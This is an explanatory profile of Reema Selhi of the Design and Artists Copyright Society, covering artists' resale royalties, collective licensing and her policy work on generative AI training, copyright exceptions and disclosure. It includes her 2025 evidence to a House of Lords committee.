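# Reema Selhi: career in copyright policy and role at DACS

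## Selhi's training, her post at DACS and her board roles

Reema Selhi is a UK-qualified lawyer who works on copyright policy for visual artists. She is Head of Policy and International at the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), a not-for-profit organisation that manages the rights of painters, sculptors, photographers and illustrators and pays them royalties. She also sits on the boards of several arts and copyright bodies. She has recently worked on policy for generative AI, which is trained on existing works. In December 2025 she gave evidence to a House of Lords committee.

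### DACS and the income it collects

Artists set up DACS in 1984. It is a collective management organisation (CMO), which licenses rights on behalf of many rights holders and distributes the money to them. DACS (2019) told the New Zealand government that it acted for 100,000 artists. By September 2023 the figure was 180,000, according to a press release from Directors UK (2023), the professional association of film and television directors. Many of these artists live abroad, and DACS represents them through partner societies in their own countries. The money it distributes comes from the resale of artworks, collective licences and licences that DACS sells directly.

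Resale brings in the most. The Artist's Resale Right (ARR) gives artists a royalty each time an auction house, gallery or dealer resells one of their works. It lasts as long as copyright, which is the artist's lifetime plus 70 years. The UK government's guidance, *Artist's Resale Right*, sets the minimum sale price at £1,000. The rate is 4% of the first £50,000 and 3% of the next £150,000, then falls in steps to 0.25% of anything above £500,000. A work that resells for £200,000 earns £6,500. The royalty is capped at £12,500 per sale, which it reaches at a price of £2 million. Private sales between individuals and sales to public, non-profit museums earn no royalty. A dealer who bought a work directly from the artist less than three years earlier can also resell it for up to £10,000 without a royalty.

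Artists cannot bill the dealer themselves. A collecting society, either DACS or the smaller Artists' Collecting Society, collects the royalty, takes a share and passes on the rest. A critic of the scheme in The Art Newspaper put that share at 15%.

A collective licence covers works by many rights holders, who share the fees. It lets a teacher photocopy an illustrated page without first asking the illustrator. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells collective licences for copying from books, journals and magazines. DACS is one of its four members and receives part of the fees on behalf of visual artists, who claim their share through a DACS scheme called Payback.

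Direct licensing is the simplest arrangement. A copyright licence is permission from the rights holder to use a work, usually for a fee. A publisher that wants to put a painting on a book cover applies to DACS, which grants the licence, collects the fee and passes it to the artist, minus commission. DACS also runs Artimage, a picture library.

ARR accounts for much of what DACS pays out, which helps explain what Selhi's job involves. In 2017 it made up £9.4 million, or 62%, of the £15.2 million DACS paid. The share is lower over the longer run. Zimmermann, then DACS's chief operating officer, put the total since 1984 at nearly £200 million, half of it from ARR, in a set of training slides called *Artistic Works*.

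All this income depends on legislation. The UK introduced ARR in 2006, and DACS can charge for a licence only where the law requires permission. Copyright exceptions remove that requirement for particular uses. A text and data mining (TDM) exception, for example, lets people copy works for computer analysis without the rights holder's permission. Under an opt-out, AI developers may train on a work unless its rights holder objects. Under either rule, DACS would have less to sell or would have to rely on artists to object in time. A head of policy at a body like DACS answers government consultations, briefs parliamentarians, runs campaigns and agrees common positions with other rights holders' organisations. Selhi's name appears on most of these kinds of work.

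### Education and posts

Selhi holds a BA (Hons) from University College London and studied at Central Saint Martins, an art and design college of the University of the Arts London. Both facts come from *Reema Selhi*, a speaker page that CEPIC, the European picture agencies' association, published for a conference in May 2025. The page gives no subject or year for either. It describes her as a "UK-qualified lawyer" but doesn't specify whether she is a solicitor or a barrister, or in which UK jurisdiction she qualified.

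She was at DACS by 29 March 2019, when she signed the letter to New Zealand as Legal and Policy Manager. She had the same title when the International Authors Forum, a network of authors' organisations, announced a DACS campaign that began that June (Alcott, *DACS launches #FairShareforArtists campaign*). By 2022 she was Head of Policy and International, according to Manchester Animation Festival's *Reema Selhi* (2022).

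The new title dropped the word "legal". In 2024, DACS's fortieth year, Paul Kowalewski signed an article on the worldwide spread of ARR, *Towards a global resale right*, as DACS's Legal Manager. DACS may have split one job into two as it grew, but the titles alone are not enough to confirm this.

None of her published biographies gives the year she joined DACS or mentions any legal practice before then. The British Copyright Council, a forum for copyright organisations, lists her as DACS's Head of Policy and International on its undated board page, *Who we are*. It is unconfirmed whether she still held the post in late 2026.

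### Board roles

Selhi's earliest recorded board seat is at a-n, the Artists Information Company, a membership organisation for artists. She became a director on 25 September 2020, according to the UK's official company register (Companies House, *Filing history for AN:ARTISTS INFORMATION COMPANY (01626331)*). The board sets the organisation's policy and strategy and meets at least four times a year. Members typically serve three years, according to a-n's *New Board and Artists Council appointments*, so a typical term would have ended in September 2023.

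She seems to have stayed longer. She appears in a-n's group photograph of its 2023 board, and Companies House filings up to 26 March 2024 include no notice of her leaving. This is good evidence, but not proof, because a-n has filed late before. One of her fellow directors joined the board in September 2019, and a-n did not report it until June 2021.

By 2022 she was also Vice Chair of the Alliance for Intellectual Property, a coalition whose members include music and publishing bodies, the Premier League and the toy industry's trade association. The date she took the role is unknown because the evidence comes from biographies. The Alliance's *Meet our members* gives the same title to Dids Macdonald, who runs a body representing designers, so Selhi shares the position.

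On 7 March 2024 she became a trustee of the Institute of Contemporary Arts (ICA), a London arts centre. Trustees are responsible for controlling a charity's work and management. Four other people joined the board on the same day, according to the Charity Commission's list of trustees. The list names Selhi alongside a chair who took office on 20 October 2025, so she was still on the board on or after that date.

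Her seat on the British Copyright Council is the board role most relevant to her policy work. She became a director on 19 September 2024, according to Companies House's *People for BRITISH COPYRIGHT COUNCIL (06290126)*. The council dates from 1965 and brings together organisations for writers, musicians, performers, publishers and artists. Government departments consult it, and it has observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Its members debate proposed changes in the law until they reach a common view, which the council then puts to ministers.

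The British Copyright Council's *Copyright and Technology Working Group* lists Selhi and Zimmermann as DACS's nominees to a group that meets six times a year and writes most of the council's consultation responses. The list has no date, but it includes a publishers' delegate who left the council's board in October 2023, so Selhi was probably helping to shape the council's positions before she became a director.

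### Policy work outside AI

Brexit put ARR in doubt because the UK had introduced it under a 2001 European directive. Before the UK left, DACS wrote a guide for artists, which a-n published. In the guide, DACS warned that Parliament, once free of European standards, might adopt wider copyright exceptions, and that opponents in the art trade might challenge ARR. It replied to the trade that royalties came to less than 1% of UK sales of modern, post-war and contemporary art. The guide is unsigned, so it shows DACS's position but not Selhi's part in forming it.

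Selhi wrote and signed the letter to New Zealand on DACS's behalf. New Zealand's government had proposed a resale right in 2007 and most of those it consulted were in favour, but no law had followed. She presented the right as a matter of income, noting that most artists in the UK earned less than £5,000 a year after tax and that DACS's payments to artists in 2017 were larger than the £11.9 million that Arts Council England awarded them in grants.

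It then addressed the objection that a royalty drives sales to countries without one. DACS pointed out that UK art sales had continued to grow since 2006, to more than $14 billion, but this is weak evidence because sales might have grown faster without the royalty. DACS also cited better evidence, a 2017 study in which the economists Joëlle Farchy and Kathryn Graddy looked for harm to the market or a shift of sales abroad and found no sign of either.

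Since 1 December 2024, under a trade agreement between the two countries, British artists have received royalties on qualifying resales in New Zealand, and New Zealand artists on resales in the UK. No evidence links the 2019 letter to this change.

In the UK, DACS started its Fair Share for Artists campaign in June 2019 to defend ARR, with the support of artists including Jeremy Deller. Alcott named Selhi as the contact for authors' organisations that wanted to sign up. She therefore worked on the campaign, though the announcement does not credit her with devising or leading it.

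The resale right survived the UK's departure from the European Union. DACS's *Copyright Uncovered*, an unsigned article from the months after the departure, explains that the trade deal of December 2020 obliges both sides to maintain the right. It was at risk again in 2023, when the government drew up a list of former European laws to revoke at the end of that year, but DACS's *Artist's Resale Right* recounts that the government left ARR off the list. By then DACS had paid more than £120 million in resale royalties to over 6,000 artists and heirs.

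The argument over whether ARR is fair has continued. The critic in The Art Newspaper accepted that the trade deal had made the right permanent in some form, but said its image as a help to poor artists was unjustified. DACS replied, in the letter that Selhi signed, that more than half of the artists and estates receiving royalties each year sell only works priced at £5,000 or less. Both sides can be right, because the number of recipients does not show where most of the money goes. At current rates, a £5,000 sale earns £200 in royalties and a £2 million sale earns £12,500.

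Selhi has also argued for a levy on private copying. In September 2023 DACS and three other royalty-collecting bodies gave evidence on creators' pay to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee. They asked for a commissioner for freelancers and for a scheme, the Smart Fund, to compensate creators when people store and share their work on digital devices. Directors UK counted 45 countries with similar schemes. In the joint press release Selhi defended the fund as a tested idea and said, "Leave copyright exceptions alone." She argued that changing them would give large technology companies an opening to push for deregulation. DACS had raised the same worry about exceptions in relation to Brexit.

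Selhi also helped set up a parliamentary group, according to the Alliance for Intellectual Property, which credits her with supporting DACS's policy and public affairs work, "including the establishment of the APPG for visual arts". The Alliance does not call her the group's founder. An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest in a subject. It cannot make law, but it gives outside organisations a regular audience.

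### How her biographies changed

Speakers and authors usually supply their own biographies, which organisers print with little or no editing. Selhi's biographies are therefore a fair guide to how she or DACS wished to present her, but they are unreliable for dates. Registers are better for dates because companies and charities must report appointments to them, but they don't describe the work a person does. Four of her biographies are detailed enough to compare, and all four include her current title at DACS and the post of Vice Chair at the Alliance.

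| Biography | Date | a-n board | ICA trustee | British Copyright Council director | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Animation Festival | 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Journal article | 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alliance for Intellectual Property | Undated | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CEPIC | May 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The journal article, Selhi's *AI and Artists* (2024), appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of IP in Practice*. It is about generative AI and draws on a 2023 DACS survey of artists. Yet the biography printed with it does not mention AI and repeats the 2022 festival text almost word for word, most likely because she or DACS reused an old paragraph. Dating her interest in AI from her biographies would therefore place it at least a year too late.

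The Alliance's undated version was probably written or revised between March and September 2024. It includes the ICA, which places it after 7 March, but leaves out the British Copyright Council, which she joined that September. Both this version and CEPIC's write "Institute of Contemporary Art" without the final "s", which suggests that they come from the same supplied text.

The first dated biography of Selhi to mention AI is CEPIC's, from May 2025. It describes her as supporting DACS's work "on the intersection of AI and copyright", alongside campaigns on artists' rights and the parliamentary group. Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions from the public, says in its undated profile *Reema Selhi* that she leads DACS's policy work on AI and copyright. The difference may reflect a growth in her responsibilities or only a different editor.

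CEPIC's version also omits a-n. She may have left that board by then, since she had served well over the usual three years, but people drop roles from short biographies for many reasons.

CEPIC published the biography because Selhi was speaking at its conference on 14 May 2025, in a session called "To Opt-In, or to Opt-Out: That Is the Question". An opt-in requires developers to get the rights holder's agreement before they train on a work, while an opt-out lets them train on it unless the rights holder objects. The choice was a current concern for her audience of picture agencies because the UK government then favoured an opt-out. The government dropped that preference in March 2026, as Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, recalled in a letter to a minister, *AI and copyright* (2026).

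## How generative AI entered Selhi's work, 2021 to 2024

Selhi was working on AI at least five years before a dated biography mentioned it. In early 2020 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) asked for views on AI. DACS's reply, *WIPO consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy*, lists her as the contact, though this doesn't prove that she wrote it. The reply is undated, but its footnotes cite web pages that DACS consulted on 14 February 2020.

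DACS argued there that licences could give AI developers the works they needed, so governments had no reason to widen copyright exceptions. It also argued that AI output "can only ever be a derivative work". Both claims reappear in the article Selhi published in 2024. DACS also objected to developers calling artworks "data". One developer had described feeding a system 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century. DACS feared that if lawmakers used the same term, they would overlook the artists who still had rights in some of the pictures.

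### The data mining exception

In October 2021, the UK government's Intellectual Property Office (IPO) asked whether to change the copyright exception for text and data mining. Since 2014, the exception had let researchers mine works for non-commercial purposes if they had lawful access to them. A company training a commercial model generally needed a licence. The options in the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* ranged from leaving the law alone to more interventionist changes.

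DACS held an online meeting of artists and artists' estates on 2 December 2021 to prepare its response to the IPO. Participants described how they used AI and how their own work was being used by it. DACS turned their testimony into a report, which formed the basis of the response in January 2022. DACS did not name an author when it announced the report, so Selhi's part in it is unknown.

On 28 June 2022, after receiving 88 written submissions, the government instead announced an exception for mining "for any purpose", according to its *Artificial Intelligence and IP*. In a press release with the same title, it said this would help make the country a location of choice for AI development. Rights holders could still charge for access to their works, but could not charge extra for mining them. The publisher of a subscription database could therefore still have sold access, but an illustrator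 who shows pictures on an open website would have had much less to sell, because anyone can already look at them lawfully.

DACS objected that the exception covered commercial uses and would undermine licensing, a vital source of income for artists. Early in 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the government to pause. DACS had given evidence to the committee's inquiry, as it noted in *New report urges the Government to recognise the value of creators*. The committee later heard from Selhi in December 2025.

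On 1 February 2023, in a Commons debate secured by the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney, the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals", though the formal process of agreeing this across government was still under way. Freeman had publicly backed the exception as minister the previous June. He now said that it had met "a huge response", but that some of the problems it was meant to address were real. Researchers had complained that they could not find the owners of material on the internet to ask for permission.

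DACS said its evidence and briefings had contributed to the withdrawal. This is plausible, but much of the creative sector had lobbied for the same result, and Freeman did not mention DACS in his speech.

The dispute began before most people had come across generative AI. Olney said that "when I applied for the debate, no one had heard of ChatGPT" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). From then on, Selhi and DACS were arguing about products that artists' own clients could use.

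### Selhi on the 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the government published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, on regulating AI. It proposed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. Separately, the IPO was to write a code of practice by the summer, and AI firms that signed up to it could expect rights holders to offer them a reasonable licence. In a statement DACS published soon after the white paper, Selhi said it "does not offer adequate security for visual artists' rights". She wanted assurances that the new framework would preserve intellectual property.

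Her second statement accompanied DACS's response to the consultation, which closed on 21 June. She welcomed the principles but complained that the white paper "explicitly excludes the rights of content producers" from the framework. The exclusion meant that the new transparency principle would not by itself help artists learn who had copied their work, though artists kept their existing rights and the IPO was dealing with copyright through the code.

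DACS set out unsigned recommendations below her statement. It asked for an opt-in, labels on AI-generated output, more affordable ways for artists to sue and a freelance commissioner.

Selhi spoke for DACS again later that year, when the Commons culture committee recommended that the government keep strong copyright law and make clear that AI developers need licences. In DACS's *Report recommends support for creatives as AI use grows* (2023), she called for developers to disclose their training data and for mechanisms that let artists consent and receive fair payment. By then the IPO's code was late or nearly late. On 24 July, the minister Viscount Camrose was still describing talks about it in a Lords debate for which DACS had briefed peers.

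On 3 November 2023, DACS took its case to a wider audience with a panel at the British Library. The panel was part of the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the government's AI Safety Summit, and consisted of two artists, a copyright academic, an AI strategist and DACS's chief executive, Christian Zimmermann. DACS's *AI & Creativity* does not list Selhi among the speakers.

Bergson, who attended the event, wrote in *Event Report* that filmmakers and writers in a second conversation that afternoon praised AI for letting more people make art. Matthew Blakemore, the AI strategist on DACS's panel, nevertheless agreed that failing to protect artists would have serious consequences.

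| Date | DACS's work on AI | Person named |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Reply to WIPO | Selhi, as contact |
| December 2021 to January 2022 | Artists' meeting, report and response to the IPO | None |
| 2022 | Objection to the exception | Gilane Tawadros |
| February 2023 | Comment on the withdrawal | Zimmermann |
| Spring 2023 | First statement on the white paper | Selhi |
| 2023 | Response to the white paper consultation | Selhi |
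| July 2023 | Briefing for the Lords debate | None |
| 2023 | Comment on the Commons committee's report | Selhi |
| November 2023 | AI Fringe panel | Zimmermann |
| January 2024 | Comment on the survey of artists | Zimmermann |
| 2024 | Journal article | Selhi |

Zimmermann spoke for DACS at its most public moments, while Selhi commented on government and parliamentary documents. Selhi may well have drafted some of the unsigned work as part of her job.

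### The survey of late 2023

On 8 September 2023, DACS invited artists to take part in its survey, which it planned to close on 2 October. It sent the survey to all 180,000 of its artist members worldwide, according to Clarke's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns* (2024). It also publicised the survey on social media. Of the 1,000 people who responded, 94.2% were artists and the rest were artists' representatives or beneficiaries, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in* (2024). In total, 352 respondents left comments.

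The main results come from DACS's *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better*. The figures on jobs, style and barriers come from DJS Research, and the estimate of AI use comes from DACS's *AI & Artists*.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Have had no formal training in AI | 96% |
| Want developers to ask before training on their work | 95% |
| Want payment for training | 94% |
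| Want credit for training | 93% |
| Want government safeguards and regulation | 89% |
| Would sign up for a paid licensing scheme | 84% |
| Expect AI to replace jobs and opportunities | 77% |
| Worry about AI training on their work | 74% |
| Worry about AI imitating their style | 69% |
| Use AI in their practice or for related tasks | About a third |
| See a lack of skills and training as a barrier | 31% |

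If everyone answered both questions, at least 58% of respondents were worried about AI training and would also join a paid licensing scheme. Many of them therefore objected to the terms on which developers were using their work, not necessarily to all use of it.

These results are a much less certain guide to UK artists in general. Respondents chose to take part, and they made up fewer than one in 180 of the people DACS says it contacted. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. The invitation may have encouraged this by telling artists that the results would help their voices to be heard in debates about regulation. However, DACS also asked about uses of AI and training needs, so it was not only inviting complaints.

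Artists who already receive royalties through DACS also have a reason to favour licensing. DACS has an interest too, since Zimmermann used the results to recommend blanket licences run by "trusted brokers such as DACS". Of the artists surveyed, 85% had been practising for more than ten years, so few were newcomers. DACS's headline refers to "UK artists", although its membership is international.

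The wording of the questions matters most for the 84% figure, but DACS's summary does not reproduce them. DACS reports that these respondents "would sign up for" a mechanism to pay them when AI uses their work, while Selhi writes that they "favour a copyright licensing scheme". An artist who would rather forbid training altogether might still sign up to get something from a practice that seemed unstoppable.

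The survey is good evidence that many established artists in DACS's network were worried and wanted a say. It cannot give reliable percentages for the whole profession, and neither could a larger sample recruited in the same way.

### The five recommendations in Selhi's article

Selhi's article in the *Journal of IP in Practice* presents the survey and uses it to support five recommendations to the government. The recommendations are DACS's, and she writes throughout as its representative. One passage on the value of human creativity is almost identical to one in DACS's unsigned response to the white paper, so she either helped draft that response or borrowed from it.

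Her first recommendation is that developers obtain artists' consent and pay them. She accepts that opt-out tools give artists some control and wants developers to respect them, but says they cannot replace licences for works that developers "are – and have been" using. An opt-out can only prevent future copying. Once a developer has trained a model on a painting, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned from it. DACS had made the same point in its response to the white paper, arguing that opt-outs are insufficient where models cannot "unlearn". An opt-out also brings the artist no money, whereas a licence normally does.

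This argument is strong for past training but weaker for future training, where a reliable opt-out would at least let artists refuse. Licensing also has costs. In its 2021 consultation, the government pointed to the expense of finding rights holders and drawing up agreements, the same difficulty researchers had described to Freeman. Collective licences reduce this expense because a developer can deal with one society instead of many artists.

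Selhi wants developers to disclose what they trained on and where they got it. Artists could then check whether a third party, such as a picture library, had wrongly authorised the use of their work. She models this on data protection law because it lets people see, correct and erase the data that others hold about them. Erasure would be difficult because models cannot easily unlearn training data, a problem that she and DACS raise in objecting to opt-outs.

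Her third recommendation, on regulation, is the least developed. She cites the 89% who wanted safeguards and their fears about personal data, misinformation and deepfakes, but proposes no particular law or regulator.

On international competitiveness, Selhi opposes any new copyright exception and asks the UK to adopt payment schemes that other countries use. These include blanket licences, which give a user access to a whole catalogue for one fee, and levies, such as the proposed Smart Fund she defended in 2023. She says the UK has "historically rejected" both, which is too sweeping because the Copyright Licensing Agency already sells collective licences there. She does not name a country whose scheme covers AI training, and says only that some are "looking to apply" theirs to it.

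Levies are also in tension with her first recommendation, because they usually compensate creators for copying that the law allows without their permission. A levy on AI training could therefore pay artists without giving them the right to refuse. Selhi does not discuss this trade-off.

The last recommendation is to encourage human creativity through better pay and through AI training for all ages. She infers that artists cannot access courses from the 96% who had no formal training, most of them experienced artists. The figure doesn't establish this, because some may never have looked for a course, and only 31% called a lack of skills and training a barrier.

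### The claim that AI has no original thought

Selhi writes that generative models "are not capable of original thought" and that their outputs derive from artists' works. She cites no source for either claim.

An image model learns from very large numbers of existing pictures and could not produce its own without them. But this does not make every output a copy. Painters also learn from other people's paintings, and the test in copyright law is whether someone has taken a substantial part of a particular work.

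Originality is harder to judge. The IPO explained in 2021 that originality under UK law depends on an author's "free and creative choices", which fits Selhi's view that creativity is human. But the law then also protected computer-generated works with no human author, for 50 years. It treated a work that a person made with AI's help like one made with any other tool, if it expressed the person's own creativity. About a third of DACS's respondents were using AI, so describing all AI output as derivative could disadvantage some of the artists DACS represents. AI has also changed greatly since 2024, so a flat statement about what it cannot do needs newer evidence than the article offers.

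Her case for licensing does not depend on this claim. Data mining usually involves copying, and copying a protected work requires a licence or an exception, even if the model's output is original.

The more serious challenge is to whether copyright should control this kind of copying at all. *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022), an academic response to the IPO, proposed reconsidering how far the right to prevent reproduction should extend and warned that licensing might reinforce "information monopolies". *ARTificial*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues more broadly that copyright is the wrong tool for dealing with generative AI, because past expansions of copyright have often restricted access to knowledge.

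The warning about monopolies has merit, since large developers can afford licences that small ones and researchers cannot. But it does not justify making illustrators bear the cost of keeping AI development open, particularly when the companies using their pictures compete with them for commissions.

### The £12,500 figure

Selhi puts artists' median pay at £12,500 a year, citing "the most recent available data". Her footnote cites a report on 2016 data by the research firm TBR, which also produced a summary, *Livelihoods of Visual Artists* (2018). The data were about eight years old when her article appeared. DACS had attributed the same figure to "a recent survey" in its white paper response.

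TBR surveyed 2,007 artists in England in March 2016. Hill Strategies' *Livelihoods of Visual Artists* (2019) cautioned that it is uncertain how representative they were, because they had volunteered. ArtsProfessional reported that they earned an average of £16,150, including £6,020 from art, and that about two-thirds made less than £5,000 from art. Median income from art must therefore have been below £5,000, so the £12,500 must include other income, which Selhi's phrase "median pay for an artist" does not make clear.

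In November 2024, CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, published a survey of 1,451 visual artists that DACS had commissioned and funded. CREATe's *New Report* (2024) gives a median self-employed income of £12,500 for those whose main occupation was art. With other jobs included, the median was £17,500, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities*.

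The match with Selhi's number is largely a coincidence, because the two surveys measured different kinds of income in different groups. It may also come from researchers asking about income in bands. The £12,500 figure is the midpoint between £10,000 and £15,000, and CREATe's medians for women (£7,500) and disabled artists (£3,750) also look like band midpoints. If so, the true median could be a few thousand pounds higher or lower.

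Selhi was right that artists earn little, but low pay is weak evidence of AI's effect on their income. CREATe found that median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, and generative AI was widely available only at the very end of that period. Its lead researchers, Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, stressed the pandemic, Brexit and inequality among artists as causes. Selhi makes the more limited claim that artists fear AI could drive their pay down further. Some of the survey's respondents reported that clients were already choosing AI images over their work, but she gives no figure for the income they lost or for how much of it a training royalty would restore.

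## Selhi's evidence to the House of Lords in December 2025 and what followed

In December 2024 a new UK government returned to the data mining exception that its predecessor had abandoned in 2023. It consulted until February 2025 on four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring a licence for all AI training, creating a broad exception for commercial text and data mining, or combining that exception with an opt-out and some disclosure by developers. The government preferred the last option, which was close to the European Union's rules.

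The government received more than 11,500 responses to its consultation, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). Of the 10,112 submitted through the online form, 88% favoured licensing in all cases and 3% favoured the government's option. The respondents had volunteered, as they had in DACS's own survey.

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tried to add a disclosure duty for AI developers to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Her amendments failed, but the Act required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic assessment, by March 2026. In September 2025 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told a Commons committee that the government no longer had a preferred option.

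Selhi gave evidence on licensing to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 December 2025. She told its members that DACS represented 150,000 artists, fewer than the 180,000 reported in 2023, according to the committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). She appeared alongside Serena Dederding, general counsel of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), and Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had worked at the image-generation company Stability AI and ran Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights.

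### Content deals and copyright licences

Selhi first said that the agreements then in the news were "content deals rather than copyright licences". She gave the example of a partnership between Getty Images, a picture agency, and Perplexity, an AI search company. It gave Perplexity access to high-quality images and their metadata, such as captions. She said many rights holders gained nothing from such agreements because AI companies did not think they needed copyright permission.

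Newton-Rex named Getty's agreements as examples of licensing, without making this distinction. One contract can supply files and grant permission to use them, so the two categories overlap. But Google's evidence to the same inquiry supports Selhi's main point. Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on intellectual property, said the company did not believe it should license content that was freely available on the open web, but she saw a market for archives and specialised datasets. On that view, developers pay only for files they cannot get otherwise.

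DACS had tried to sell permission to use images without supplying the files. Selhi said it approached almost every company that makes image generators, and many replied that they would wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. DACS could also supply files from its bank of about 200,000 images, presumably the Artimage library, which included a few that the Andy Warhol Foundation had released only to DACS. No AI company wanted to pay for the bank, and Selhi said this was because they could probably get the content free elsewhere.

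That cannot be the whole explanation, because she said the Warhol images were not available elsewhere. Size probably mattered too. Newton-Rex told the committee that the dataset behind Stability AI's image generator held 5 billion images, 25,000 times as many as DACS had. DACS's images would add almost nothing to a general model trained at that scale.

A small collection is more useful for fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing model on selected examples. Selhi saw "a huge opportunity" in this. She imagined a fashion house licensing a young artist's whole collection, or gallery visitors playing with AI images based on one artist's work. Blanket licences would cover the large general models.

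Selhi said that 84% of artists in DACS's 2023 survey "would agree to license their works if they were paid". Her claim was stronger than DACS's own summary of the result, but the committee repeated it in its report.

### Why the source of an image matters

The CLA told the committee that it planned to launch a licence for AI training within the next year. The licence would apply only to text and would cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a system looks up documents as it answers a question. The CLA was developing it with the two member societies that represent authors and publishers. Authors and publishers could choose whether to take part.

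DACS and PICSEL, the CLA's other member for visual artists, had not joined. Selhi said they first needed to work out where developers had obtained the images they used.

Suppose a publisher reproduces a painting in a book, and a gallery visitor photographs the same painting and posts the photograph online. An AI developer could have copied either image. If it scanned the book, the copying resembles what the CLA already licenses, and the publisher and author might share the fee with the painter. If it took the photograph from a website, the book's publisher has no claim, but the photographer may own a separate copyright. DACS cannot tell which licence should apply or who should share the money until it knows which copy the developer used.

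This is a good reason to keep images out of a licence designed for books and journals, but a weaker one for having no image licence at all, because the parties can agree a price without tracing every work. Newton-Rex described a deal in which Stability AI licensed 800,000 songs for a share of revenue. DACS could seek similar terms and divide the money according to artists' claims, much as it already does with photocopying fees. Payments would be less precise than Selhi wanted, and some artists would receive too much or too little.

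### The ten-point framework

DACS had set out what it wanted to know in April 2025, in a research report prompted by the government's consultation. With PICSEL and a think tank, Convocation Research and Design Labs, it proposed that developers disclose ten things:

1. the sources and owners of each dataset, with web addresses for public material
2. details of individual works, such as image size, metadata and labels
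3. when they collected the data
4. where the dataset is located
5. the legal basis for using each dataset
6. how much each source contributed to the training
7. the region where training took place
8. what they did to comply with UK copyright law, and with opt-outs in any country
9. any third parties that supplied data
10. the automated tools that gathered it

Selhi told the committee that DACS would receive much of this information from any other licensee. That is plausible for the source of a picture and the date of copying, but much less so for the sixth item, because a publisher licensing a cover image has nothing comparable to report.

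Viscount Colville of Culross, a committee member who works in television, objected that such detailed demands might drive AI developers away from Britain, and that creators would then lose both licensing income and useful tools. Selhi answered that developers could give DACS the information under a confidentiality agreement, and that much of it was not a trade secret. The sixth item is again the hardest to defend. OpenAI told the inquiry that developers invest heavily in refining their data, and the balance between sources is part of that work.

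Colville then pressed her on cost. Developers had repeatedly told the committee that collecting every web address would make it too expensive to build models in the UK. Selhi called this a question of proportionality. She said AI companies were building on creative work without paying for it, and "that is not a proportionate response either". She suggested that the government help both sides design something cheaper, as long as it still made licensing possible.

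In her reply, she addressed who should bear the cost but did not say how large it was. Newton-Rex addressed its size more directly, saying that developers already keep records of where their data came from because they will want to train another model later. He thought they needed to disclose only enough for someone else to reconstruct the dataset.

Newton-Rex disagreed with Selhi about confidentiality. He said most rights holders, especially individuals, could not use the information to defend their rights unless it was public. Selhi's proposal depends on a developer agreeing to negotiate, and she had just described companies that would not. It would also do little for artists who belong to no collecting society. In her 2024 article, she had wanted artists themselves to be able to check how developers had obtained their work, which is closer to Newton-Rex's position. Confidential disclosure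 might still be enough for DACS to set a fee once talks had begun.

### The technology industry's reply

A week later, three industry representatives gave evidence to the committee. Matthew Sinclair spoke for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, Vinous Ali for the Startup Coalition and Antony Walker for the trade body techUK. The transcript of their session is also titled *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2025).

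Sinclair argued that developers should not have to pay for the material they train on. He said people learn from what they read without owing its authors anything further, and that AI models do the same. He said the value of any single item in a model trained on the internet was "in effect, zero". He also accepted that developers make copies during training, and said this was why they needed an exception. His acceptance that copying takes place helps Selhi, because DACS licenses the right to control copying.

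Colville put Newton-Rex's point about record-keeping to Sinclair, who said it was wrong. Sinclair argued that a legal duty would mean producing billions or even trillions of web addresses and would help attackers plant harmful material in training data. Ali said that even storing such records in searchable form would be costly for start-ups.

Newton-Rex and Sinclair were partly describing different tasks. Keeping an existing log costs little, but cleaning it, publishing it and letting millions of people search it costs more. Full publication is still possible. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has released the data pipeline for its OLMo language models, including a dataset of 3 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Web addresses alone would help painters less than writers, because a page showing a painting may not name the artist. This is a reason for DACS's second request,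 which was for details of each work.

Walker offered a better argument against Selhi. He pointed out that large rights holders had signed many deals in the United States without any law requiring disclosure. If their boards could price those deals, he doubted that detailed transparency was necessary. But a picture agency selling its own catalogue knows what is in it. DACS lacks that information because it wants payment for works that developers may already have copied from unknown places.

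Walker also defended a copyright exception with an opt-out, which the government no longer preferred. He argued that it would bring AI training to the UK and that developers would then seek licences from those who had opted out. Selhi told the committee that this misunderstood how artists work, since some produce 1,000 or 2,000 images a day and would have to opt all of them out. Newton-Rex had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of people used it. He thought many had missed or not understood the email about the scheme.

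### Selhi's request to rule out an exception

Selhi asked the government to announce, before Christmas if possible, that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception. Dederding and Newton-Rex agreed. Australia had ruled one out on 26 October 2025, and Selhi said that "anecdotally" this had encouraged licensing there. This is very weak evidence, because only five weeks had passed and she gave no figures or examples.

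Her account of the companies that chose to wait is better evidence, because DACS had dealt with them itself. It shows that uncertainty gave them a reason to delay, but not that they would have bought licences once the uncertainty ended, since "wait and see" may have been a polite refusal.

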